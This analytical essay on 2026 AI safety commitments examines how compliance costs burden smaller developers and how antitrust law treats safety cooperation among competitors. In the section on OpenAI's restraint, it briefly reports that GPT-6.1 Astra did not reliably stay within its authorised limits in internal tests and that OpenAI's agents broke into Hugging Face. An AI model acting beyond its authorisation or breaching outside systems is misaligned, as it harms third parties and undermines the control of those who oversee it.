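President Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one hired a demanding auditor and the other a friendly one. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the companies promise to ensure that "any issues identified are remediated." The accord sets no deadline for this, so a company could release a model before fixing the issues.

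The December 3 meeting made the accord more definite. Besides hiring the auditor, each company agreed to form its internal team by December 31 and to announce by then how it would introduce controls that stop models from unexpectedly getting into other systems. The board committees have a softer deadline. CNA quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to have" them meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance. In January, outsiders should be able to check whether six auditors have been hired, which is more than most voluntary commitments allow.

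### How well companies kept earlier promises

The companies have a record on such promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the eight commitments that seven companies made in July 2023 and nine others joined later. They wrote a detailed scoring guide for each commitment and graded all sixteen companies on their public disclosures.

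OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Yet nearly all the policies in METR's comparison include a promise to protect them.

The scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, and there are good security reasons not to publish every detail. Companies could still describe the general standard they meet or have an outside party confirm that they meet it. If they do neither, the public can't tell whether they have kept their promises.

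The seven original signatories, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, scored better on average than those that joined later. This is evidence against the suspicion that the leaders write promises for others and ignore them themselves. However, the original signatories also have more staff to publish reports and more journalists asking for them. The commitments also suit their business better, since several later signatories, such as Adobe and Palantir, are not mainly developers of frontier models.

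The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, ranked companies in a similar order in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Its panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies grades in the D range. No company scored higher than a D for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival. The institute's views probably influence what it grades, but they don't obviously explain why two of the biggest developers did best.

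Both assessments suggest that leading developers keep their promises better than most other developers, but fall well short of what they promised or of what experts want. Both predate the events of 2026, which gave developers considerably more to lose by keeping their promises.

### Restraint that cost something

OpenAI faced the clearest test of whether a developer is bound by its own commitments. In September, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had an incentive to decide that the model fell just short of this level, so its decision that Astra reached it is some evidence that the framework is binding. OpenAI strengthened safeguards and limited access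 in response, but it still released the model.

OpenAI had also held back some of its work before then. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks in August, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold and stopped a significant number of research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says its new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. These measures are a real burden for a company short of both time and money.

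OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models were reaching the framework's thresholds. It had good reasons, since parts of the framework dated from 2023, and it described the new safeguards as tougher. But OpenAI could just as legally have raised the thresholds, so outsiders had to trust it to make the framework stricter.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI held back while Google and Anthropic went ahead, and for a time both competitors had higher-ranked models. This case is therefore close to the test that would best distinguish caution from self-protection.

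OpenAI seems to have sacrificed several weeks rather than a whole product line, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was near the top of the rankings by mid-November. It also had selfish reasons to be careful. Its agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and a second accident with a model that had failed the company's own tests would have been very hard to explain to customers, investors or a court.

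More importantly, OpenAI's leadership chose to hold a model back, and under the company's own rules they could have released it by judging that extra safeguards were enough. Their restraint is a reason to trust their judgment in September 2026, but a weaker reason to expect the same restraint from different leaders or from a company that has fallen further behind.

Anthropic's record is harder to assess. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead to act on its mission. thezvi agrees that it sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing, but not always. Its new 14-day wait before using a frontier model to help build later ones is definite and applies whether or not competitors do the same, but it is short enough that it probably won't set Anthropic back much. The old pledge to stop could have set the company back far more, but Anthropic withdrew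 it before it ever had to stop while a competitor kept going.

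## How compliance costs fall on other developers

OpenAI alone bore the cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A shared standard imposes such costs across the industry, including on developers that had no part in writing it. A compliance cost is whatever a developer spends or forgoes to meet a standard, and some kinds burden small companies much more than other kinds do.

### Four kinds of cost

Fixed compliance costs, such as a safety team, a set of tests, protection against the theft of model weights and a yearly audit, stay the same however much a developer sells. Variable costs grow with the number of models or the amount of use, and probably include OpenAI's new monitoring, which takes about 20% extra computing. Delay costs a developer the revenue it would have earned by releasing sooner. Some products cannot meet a rule however much the developer spends. For example, a developer that publishes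 a model's weights cannot comply with a standard that requires it to be able to withdraw a dangerous model.

This example uses invented figures to show how the first three costs add up for Alder, the hypothetical leader, and Birch, its smaller rival. Suppose Alder's revenue has grown from $10 billion to $47 billion a year, which is close to OpenAI's, while Birch's is still $200 million. A standard costs each of them $20 million a year in staff, test suites, security and audits. Testing each new model costs another $1 million, and Alder releases eight models a year to Birch's two. Each company must also wait six weeks to release its main new model, which would raise its revenue by 10%.

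| Yearly cost | Alder | Share of Alder's revenue | Birch | Share of Birch's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $20 million | 0.04% | $20 million | 10% |
| Testing each model | $8 million | 0.02% | $2 million | 1% |
| Six weeks' delay | $542 million | 1.15% | $2.3 million | 1.15% |
| Total | $570 million | 1.2% | $24.3 million | 12.2% |

Compliance costs Alder over twenty times as much as it costs Birch in dollars, but it takes ten times as large a share of Birch's revenue. Delay makes up 95% of Alder's cost, while fixed costs make up 82% of Birch's. Alder would therefore accept much more paperwork for a shorter wait, while Birch would prefer a longer wait with less paperwork.

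If Alder writes the standard, one would expect short waits and heavy documentation. Real proposals from leading developers fit this only partly. They ask for a lot of documentation, but Anthropic's chief executive proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is not short.

### How a leader can gain from a cost it also pays

A dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule also raises its competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) considers a dominant firm that sets the market price and a fringe of small competitors that take this price as given. Each small firm expands until supplying one more unit would cost as much as the unit brings in. If a rule makes that next unit more expensive to supply, the small firms sell less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the amount it already sells. It gains if the price rises by more than its own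 average cost does.

In their model, the price that the dominant firm can charge at its current output goes up by

c × s / (s + d)

Here c is the increase in the fringe's cost of supplying one more unit. If the price rose by a dollar, the fringe would sell s more units and customers would buy d fewer in total.

Suppose Alder's rule requires developers to monitor every customer's queries. This adds $1.00 to small developers' cost of processing a million tokens, but only $0.20 to Alder's average cost, because Alder has more efficient software. If s is 30 and d is 10, the price rises by $0.75 and Alder earns an extra $0.55 per million tokens. If customers can easily do without the product, so that s is 10 and d is 90, the price rises by only $0.10 and Alder loses $0.10 per million tokens.

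This strategy has advantages over cutting prices to drive a competitor out. A company that cuts its prices loses money first and may not earn it back, whereas a rule that raises competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they all survive. Such a rule can also be hard to reverse. Salop and Scheffman give mandatory product standards as an example of the strategy, because they may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Alder is in that position if the standard consists of tests it was already running.

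In an older example, the Pennington case, an industry-wide wage contract hurt small firms more than dominant ones, according to an analysis by Oliver Williamson that Salop and Scheffman cite. The large firms paid the higher wages too, but they used more machines and fewer workers for each unit they sold.

A rule that benefits a dominant firm in this way can still be good. Customers may be better off even at a higher price if the rule makes the product worth more to them, as a credible safety test might for a bank. Much of the benefit of preventing a biological attack would also go to people who never bought the model, and a calculation based only on prices and profits would leave out that benefit.

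A purely fixed cost, such as a yearly audit, doesn't change the cost of the next query, because Birch pays the same whether it answers a million queries or a billion. Birch therefore has no reason to raise its price or sell less, and c in the formula is zero. At first, the audit only costs Alder money. Alder gains later if the cost drives Birch out of business or deters someone else from starting a company.

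That gain doesn't have to be large to cover Alder's new costs. If Alder keeps half of every extra dollar of revenue as profit, it needs $40 million in new sales to recover a new fixed cost of $20 million a year. That is a fifth of what Birch's customers spend. If ten companies like Birch closed, Alder would need to win only 2% of their business. But Birch may not close, because it can keep operating for as long as its investors believe it will eventually earn enough to cover the cost.

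### What would have to be true in AI

The theory applies only if small competitors hold down the leader's price, as some seem to in AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost. The leaders would probably gain if customers could no longer use such models. But an American audit rule would not put a Chinese developer out of business, and customers who have already downloaded a model can keep running it. To raise prices much, the rule would also have to apply to the people who use these models.

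Alder must also keep the customers it wins. If another leader undercuts it, as OpenAI did when it priced its new flagship 20% below the old one, competition between the two will erase the gain. The strategy therefore makes more sense for the leading group as a whole than for any one member, and only if the members don't compete with each other for the gains. It doesn't require lasting dominance, though. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) found that such strategies do not necessarily depend on market power in the classical sense.

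New companies could replace those that leave. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* reports that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the cost of building a competitive model appears to be falling, which he considered a good sign for competition. If that cost falls, however, fixed compliance costs add proportionally more to the cost of entry. Compliance costs of $20 million add 2% when a competitive model costs $1 billion, but 20% when it costs $100 million.

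Compliance may still be a minor problem for companies that want to train at the frontier. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the price and scarcity of advanced chips already shut out most startups. Ferguson, too, was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction that could squeeze AI developers. A fixed cost would probably fall hardest on companies like Birch, which build good models cheaply and have too little revenue to absorb a large bill.

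### What happened under Europe's privacy law

No comparable data exist yet for AI safety standards, but economists have studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines the outside companies, or vendors, that websites use to show advertisements, host videos and count visitors. These vendors usually handle visitors' personal data, so the law made it riskier for websites to use them.

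The researchers followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. They visited each site repeatedly, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors the browser contacted. They started with over 375,000 pairs of websites and vendors, and could see which vendors the websites dropped when enforcement began on May 25.

| Change from before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
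|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Market concentration, the degree to which a few large vendors dominate the market, rose because websites tended to keep the biggest vendors and drop smaller ones. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most. The use of vendors that helped websites comply with privacy rules more than doubled.

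The recovery by the end of the year does not prove that the losses were temporary. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have brought vendors back after noticing that nobody was being punished. Vendor use had also been growing for years, which could have hidden a lasting loss. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group for measuring that growth, so they put more weight on their short-run results. Concentration lasted longest in advertising, the part of the industry that regulators examined most closely.

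The study is most useful for AI as evidence about how customers behave. Small vendors lost business because websites wanted fewer legal risks or better products, even where the vendors could have paid their compliance costs. A bank that is responsible for the AI it uses might likewise drop Birch and keep Alder, whose paperwork its lawyers already know. Exempting Birch wouldn't prevent this and could make it worse, since the bank would have no official test results for Birch to rely on.

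The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. A website can use dozens of vendors and remove one quickly, whereas a company that has built its software around one AI model may take months to switch. AI customers might therefore react more slowly than websites did and be slower to return. The study did not include price data, so it cannot show whether Google and Facebook were able to charge more.

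After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more vendors than those with a large share. The researchers suspect this was because fines could reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, however little of it came from Europe. Anthropic's plan to base AI fines on worldwide revenue might likewise lead large companies to avoid small partners whose compliance they cannot easily check.

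Other research on the GDPR bears more directly on new companies. Johnson and colleagues cite studies by Jia and co-authors, who found that the law coincided with lower venture capital investment in European technology firms. Fixed costs deter entry in this way, although researchers have little evidence about companies that never started.

### What AI compliance costs so far

Good public estimates of what frontier safety rules cost are scarce. Ferguson told a Senate hearing in April that an AI and algorithmic-pricing rule planned under President Biden would have brought "staggering" compliance costs, according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026). He was drawing on a preliminary analysis by the FTC's economists. But the account of the hearing gives no amount, so it is of little use for comparing companies. Complying with a pricing rule would also involve different work from testing a model for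 hacking skill.

The most concrete figure comes from *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a critical article in The American Conservative, which reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If the payments are even, that is $200 million a year, which is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace and as much as Birch earns in a year.

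That comparison exaggerates Birch's problem, since an evaluator would have fewer models and employees to examine at Birch and would presumably charge less. The figure also comes from an opinion piece and describes what one rich company chose to buy, which may be far more than any law would require. Still, it suggests that $20 million is a plausible guess for a full programme with outside evaluators embedded in the company. A developer that only has to publish a framework might spend a small fraction of that.

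Europe may provide better evidence. Mills reports that the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by September 1, 2026. If companies of different sizes disclosed how many hours they spent answering, researchers could compare how much the same AI rule burdens large and small developers.

### What the critics object to

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, bases his charge of a "cartel" partly on two historical examples. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he recalls that in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose credit ratings it would accept. It never published criteria for other firms to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. These firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The second example is the waiver from competition law that European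 car manufacturers obtained in 1985. They argued that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

The rating agencies show how a rule can raise costs by limiting the number of approved examiners. If a standard recognises only three AI evaluators, those three can charge more, and they will probably serve their largest clients first. Birch could have a model ready for release and then wait two months for an appointment. A standard could avoid this by setting out what an evaluator must be able to do and accepting anyone who qualifies.

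Gomez wants the public and governments to find the solutions to AI's risks, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He objects to rules from what he calls "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). His objection is to who writes the rules, but a government could write an equally expensive rule without Alder's help, and Birch would still owe $20 million.

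Ferguson worries more about the combination of new rules and a waiver. In September, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that companies asking for both want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him calling the combination "moat-digging." His suspicion fits the theory, because a rule that weakens the fringe is worth more to leaders who can also coordinate. But his suspicion doesn't show that the costs of the rules themselves would exceed their benefits.

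Even the light White House accord has drawn this criticism. The newsletter AI Central argues that the six signatories already have the teams, outside evaluations and board committees that the accord describes. If Congress later made the accord law, other developers would have to build all of these from scratch. For now, the accord costs other developers nothing because it binds only its signatories.

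Developers of open-weight models have a separate complaint. In July, 235 companies signed a Microsoft-organised letter against restrictions on such models. The signatories warned that relying on closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They also argued that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, gave a similar reason for releasing weights: "This tech needs to be controlled by the people who use it" (BetaKit, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*).

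OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Meta all supported the letter, so this dispute doesn't divide large companies from small ones. Nvidia sells chips to many of the people who run open models. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes Meta as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process, because of its open models. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could pay for any test suite, so a rule would hurt it only by prohibiting the kind of product it wants to release.

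Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good." According to Quartz (2026), he supports mandatory safety testing for all capable models, open or closed.

The same safety test can burden one developer more than another. Suppose Alder, which sells access to its models, and Birch, a much smaller company that publishes its model weights, both build models that are very good at hacking. Alder can still sell access to vetted customers. Birch could not take back published weights, so it may have to keep them private and run an expensive online service in competition with Alder. This is hard on Birch, but publishing such a model would also be more dangerous than selling access to vetted customers.

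### How strong the replies are

Exempting smaller developers is the simplest answer to complaints about compliance costs. Anthropic's proposed framework would exempt most developers with less than $500 million in AI revenue, and existing laws also have size thresholds. Such thresholds normally exempt the companies below them, which counts against Townhall's prediction that an approval process based on model size would favour Anthropic over startups. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*, Amodei has argued that careful design can limit the power of frontier developers without harming competition or open-weight models.

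An exemption would spare Birch the regulator's requirements, but the GDPR study suggests that it could still lose cautious customers. Exemptions also create a sudden jump in costs at the revenue threshold. A developer that grew from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would take on $20 million in new costs for $2 million in extra sales. It might delay its growth or sell itself to a larger competitor, and a sale would increase concentration.

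Defenders also point out, correctly, that followers inherit methods the leaders paid to develop. METR's example policies and the Frontier Model Forum's reports show that this is valuable. Alder may have tried many tests before finding one that worked, and Birch can start with that one. But Birch still needs specialists, such as biologists, to run it, and Alder's published work doesn't lower their salaries. Followers save the most on research and the least on staff, security and audits, which are costs that recur every year.

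Delay does cost the leader the most in dollars, as the table shows. OpenAI's pauses last summer held back the work of one of the richest developers in the industry. But Alder and Birch lose the same share of revenue, and Birch may find the wait harder to survive. If Birch loses $4 million a week and needs its new model to attract investors, a six-week delay means it must find another $24 million before it can attract them. Alder can live on sales of its existing model, which may still be the best available while everyone waits.

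All three replies are stronger against the claim that safety rules must drive small developers out of business than against the milder claim that the rules put them at a disadvantage. The milder claim is probably true of any standard with large fixed costs, whatever its authors intended.

### What could lighten the burden

Lawmakers and standards bodies could scale duties to a developer's size, but this would let small companies with dangerous models avoid the stricter duties. They could instead scale duties to the model's abilities, with every developer running a cheap screening test and only those whose models scored worryingly high needing the full programme. Suppose twenty small developers would each pay $20 million for the full programme, or $400 million in total. If screening costs $200,000 each and flags two of them, the total falls to $44 million. But screening also reduces safety,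 because if the test misses one dangerous model in ten, that model is released without a closer look.

Shared test suites would reduce the largest duplicated expense. Suppose each company spends $15 million of its $20 million on building and maintaining tests. Alder and Birch could fund one suite together and divide its cost by revenue. Birch would pay about $64,000 for the tests plus $5 million for its own staff and audits, so its fixed costs would fall from 10% of revenue to about 2.5%. Alder would also save a little. But a danger missed by the shared tests would go undetected at every company, when separate tests might have caught it at one of them. Developers would also have a stronger incentive to train their models to pass the shared suite, so its owner would have to keep parts of it secret and replace them often.

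Subsidised audits would help with the costs that companies can't share. A government could pay most of Birch's bill, or it could fund the subsidy with a levy on the leading companies. A fixed budget could lead to shallow audits, especially if small companies queue for a few cheap auditors while Alder hires the best. Letting Birch choose its auditor would also encourage auditors to be lenient. The body that pays could assign the auditors and require the same depth of work for models of similar ability.

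Phase-in periods give small companies time to hire people, but capabilities spread quickly. If Birch trails Alder by seven months and has twelve extra months to comply, its models could go untested for five months after they reach the capability that worried regulators in Alder's models. Companies may also put off complying until the deadline. The European Union adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018, and Johnson and colleagues found that three quarters of the drop in vendor use came within a two-day window around the deadline. A staged schedule might work better, with security and tests for the worst dangers due immediately and less urgent documentation due later.

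Townhall favours legal liability over audits because liability scales with the harm a product causes, whereas an audit has a fixed cost that a large company can absorb far more easily than a startup. A small developer whose model harmed nobody would pay almost nothing. Liability works better for frequent, modest harms than for catastrophes. Birch could not pay for a $5 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it no more than the threat of bankruptcy already does. A law could require Birch to carry insurance, but an insurer would want to see test results before setting a price, so Birch would still have to pay for at least some of the tests.

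## What competition law allows and forbids

A shared test suite would save Birch money, but it would also be an agreement between competitors, which gets close scrutiny under competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The government can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and private parties who sue and win can recover three times their losses. Rivals still often write standards together. Courts usually accept this because a good standard makes products safer or easier to compare, but it is hard to tell such a standard from an excuse not to compete.

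### The American test

A court starts by looking for an agreement. Companies that act alike have not necessarily made one, so OpenAI was free to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on its own. But if two companies each promise to wait as long as the other does, they have probably made an agreement, even if nobody signs anything. Such promises could make it safe for developers to slow down, but they are also the kind most likely to get developers into legal trouble.

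Next, the court looks at what the agreement limits. Agreements that do nothing except fix prices, cut output or divide up customers are illegal *per se*, which means the court won't consider any justification. It judges most others under the "rule of reason," which requires the challenger to show substantial harm to competition, such as higher prices or a barrier to new companies.

If the challenger shows this, the companies must point to a benefit to competition, such as a better product. In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the engineers were arguing that competition itself was dangerous, and Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

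Even if there is a real benefit, the challenger can win by showing that the companies could have achieved it in a less restrictive way.

| Question | Sharing threat information | A common test before release | A joint limit on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreement? | Yes | Yes, if members promise to use the test | Yes, unless each company slows down independently |
| Does it limit price, output or entry? | Rarely, if the details are technical | It can limit entry | Yes, customers get better models later |
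| Does competition benefit? | Yes, products are more secure | Yes, customers can compare models | Doubtful; most of the benefit is public safety |
| Is there a less restrictive way? | Leave out prices, customers and plans | Accept other tests that work as well | Slow down alone, or ask for a law |
| Legal risk | Low | Moderate, depending on the procedure | High |

### Threats, tests and pace

In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies may generally exchange technical details, such as the signature of an attack. According to Mondaq, the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

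Some developers are cautious even about technical details. In distillation, for example, a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that the Forum's members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Yet Bloomberg had reported in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The law seems to have made this cooperation slower and narrower without preventing it.

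Sharing is legally riskier when it comes with a commercial privilege. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security consortium, got exclusive access to a powerful model, Mythos Preview. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an analysis suggesting that this exclusive access could violate the Sherman Act. Anthropic had a good security reason to limit access to a model so capable of hacking, but an excluded company might reasonably ask how Anthropic chose the members.

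A common test creates a different problem, because the body running it learns how good each unreleased model is and when it might come out. In July, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that allegedly fed private price and occupancy data into the same pricing software. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the judges found an unlawful agreement plausible partly because the hotels allegedly knew their competitors were supplying data too. SAFA could avoid a similar accusation by keeping each developer's results from the other developers and never advising anyone on when to release.

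A joint limit on pace is the hardest to defend. Just Security, which supports more cooperation, concedes that even a coordinated delay in releasing new models to the public could resemble an output restraint and might be illegal *per se*. A court could instead apply the rule of reason, since a delay for safety is not a typical cartel. But the developers would then have to explain the benefit, and their main argument, that competition makes companies release models too soon, is uncomfortably close to what the engineers said about low bids.

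Their chances would improve if they tied the delay to a specific improvement in the product. Suppose Alder and Birch discover that the same flaw lets attackers take over both their models, and agree to hold their next releases for three weeks while they fix it together. Customers get better products, and the delay ends once the flaw is fixed. A shared limit on how low their models' log-perplexity may go, with no end date, would look much more like an agreement to stop improving the models.

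If Congress imposed the same limit by law, developers wouldn't need to agree on it among themselves. They may lobby together for such a law, even if it would hurt their competitors, because American courts protect the right to petition the government.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions are already testing the limits of competition law with a proposed class action filed on September 18, described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They claim that the companies largely coordinated a slowdown on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other three publicly agreed with him. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

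The claim of an agreement looks weak on the public evidence so far. Endorsing a general idea is different from promising to delay a particular model. The companies also kept overtaking one another throughout the autumn, and OpenAI cut the price of its flagship model. The plaintiffs would need evidence of a private understanding, which they might find only if the case gets far enough for them to demand the companies' internal messages.

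The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. The Legal 500 reports that a judge recently dismissed claims by consumers who said Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. It may be just as hard to prove which AI model a subscriber would have had without a slowdown. Still, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to worry about conversations that may be legal.

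### Two standards bodies that one side captured

The Supreme Court has twice dealt with companies that used a safety standard against a competitor. In the early 1970s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, won over an important customer with a device that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers subcommittee responsible for the part of the boiler code that covered these devices.

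He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and prepared a letter asking the society whether a device with a delay complied with the code. The society passed the letter to the same chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that such a device might be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply, which had gone out on the society's letterhead, to scare off Hydrolevel's customers.

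In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held the society liable for its volunteers' anticompetitive scheme, although the society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The volunteers had appeared to speak for the society, and the Court wanted standards bodies to have a strong reason to police the people who use their name.

SAFA would face the same danger whenever someone asked what its rules mean. If an engineer on loan from Alder wrote that Birch's hacking test "may not be adequate," a bank could drop Birch the next day. Under *Hydrolevel*, SAFA couldn't escape liability by saying the engineer had acted without its approval. It could require people without ties to either company to answer such questions, and publish each question and reply.

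In the later case, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the National Fire Protection Association was considering whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Steel producers feared the competition, so together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and paid more than $100,000 for the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit producer, recruited 155 of them, including employees' relatives. The proposal lost by a few votes.

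Allied Tube argued that it had been trying to influence governments, since many states and cities routinely adopted the code as law. The Court refused to extend the protection for lobbying to companies voting in a private association with an economic interest in the outcome. Following the association's rules was not a defense either.

Developers therefore can't treat SAFA as a legislature just because lawmakers may copy its standards. The case also complicates opening SAFA to everyone, because Alder could send far more employees to a meeting than Birch could. Giving each interest group a fixed share of the votes would make packing meetings pointless.

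SAFA could gain some legal protection by adopting fair procedures that meet the criteria in Circular A-119. A 2004 American law requires courts to judge the standard-setting work of bodies that meet these criteria under the rule of reason. If such a body has notified the government, it owes only the plaintiff's actual losses if it loses an antitrust suit, instead of three times that amount. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part in setting the standards.

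In both cases, a company manipulated the process to keep out a particular product. Competition law is better suited to challenging this kind of manipulation than to challenging an expensive standard. If an honest and balanced committee adopted a test that costs $20 million, Birch would have a much weaker case, even though the cost would fall mostly on small developers.

### Whether developers need an exemption

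American companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, and the comment period closed in May, according to aicentral. Mondaq reports that the Justice Department was considering new guidance.

Losing the old guidelines probably mattered less to the leading developers than to small ones. The guidelines offered a safe zone to many collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, a limit that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have exceeded. One submission to the agencies recommended a 25% threshold for joint research, which wouldn't help those three much either.

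The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, goes much further. It would let companies exchange information about serious AI risks, including weapons, theft by foreign adversaries and loss of human control. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served any other purpose. The attorney general could still seek to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall.

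The burden of proof is a serious safeguard, because a leader that delays its competitors along with itself often has mixed motives. Alder could lose the exemption over one email celebrating Birch's lost sales.

Senator Adam Schiff's office, in its *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists price-fixing and boycotts among the things that would stay illegal, but the sentence in the bill that rules them out covers only information sharing, not joint delays. The clause on delays also isn't limited to the participants' own models, so Alder and a cloud company could notify the Justice Department that they were restricting Birch's training on safety grounds, and the notice would be exempt from public disclosure. Birch could still sue, and Alder would have to prove its motives, but Birch might run out of money first. Lawmakers could limit the clause to the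 participants' own models and set an end date for each delay.

Google is the only AI developer among the supporters named in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the sponsors' announcement.

In September, Amodei asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," The Indian Express reported. OpenAI's Chris Lehane replied that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already been working together on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Both could be right, since comparing tests is much less risky legally than agreeing on a pace of development. But by October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

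Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and look for a way to structure safety talks until Washington shows more leadership. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

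Supporters of the bill have a good case that the offer of a meeting isn't enough. Just Security, whose contributors helped to shape the bill, notes that formal opinions from the agencies often take months. Even a favourable opinion wouldn't stop a private lawsuit or a claim under state law. Supporters cite cybersecurity as a precedent, because Congress passed a statute in 2015 even though the agencies had issued their reassuring statement in 2014.

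Specialists had not moved towards supporting an exemption by mid-November. Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, although many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation of AI. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction in the Senate.

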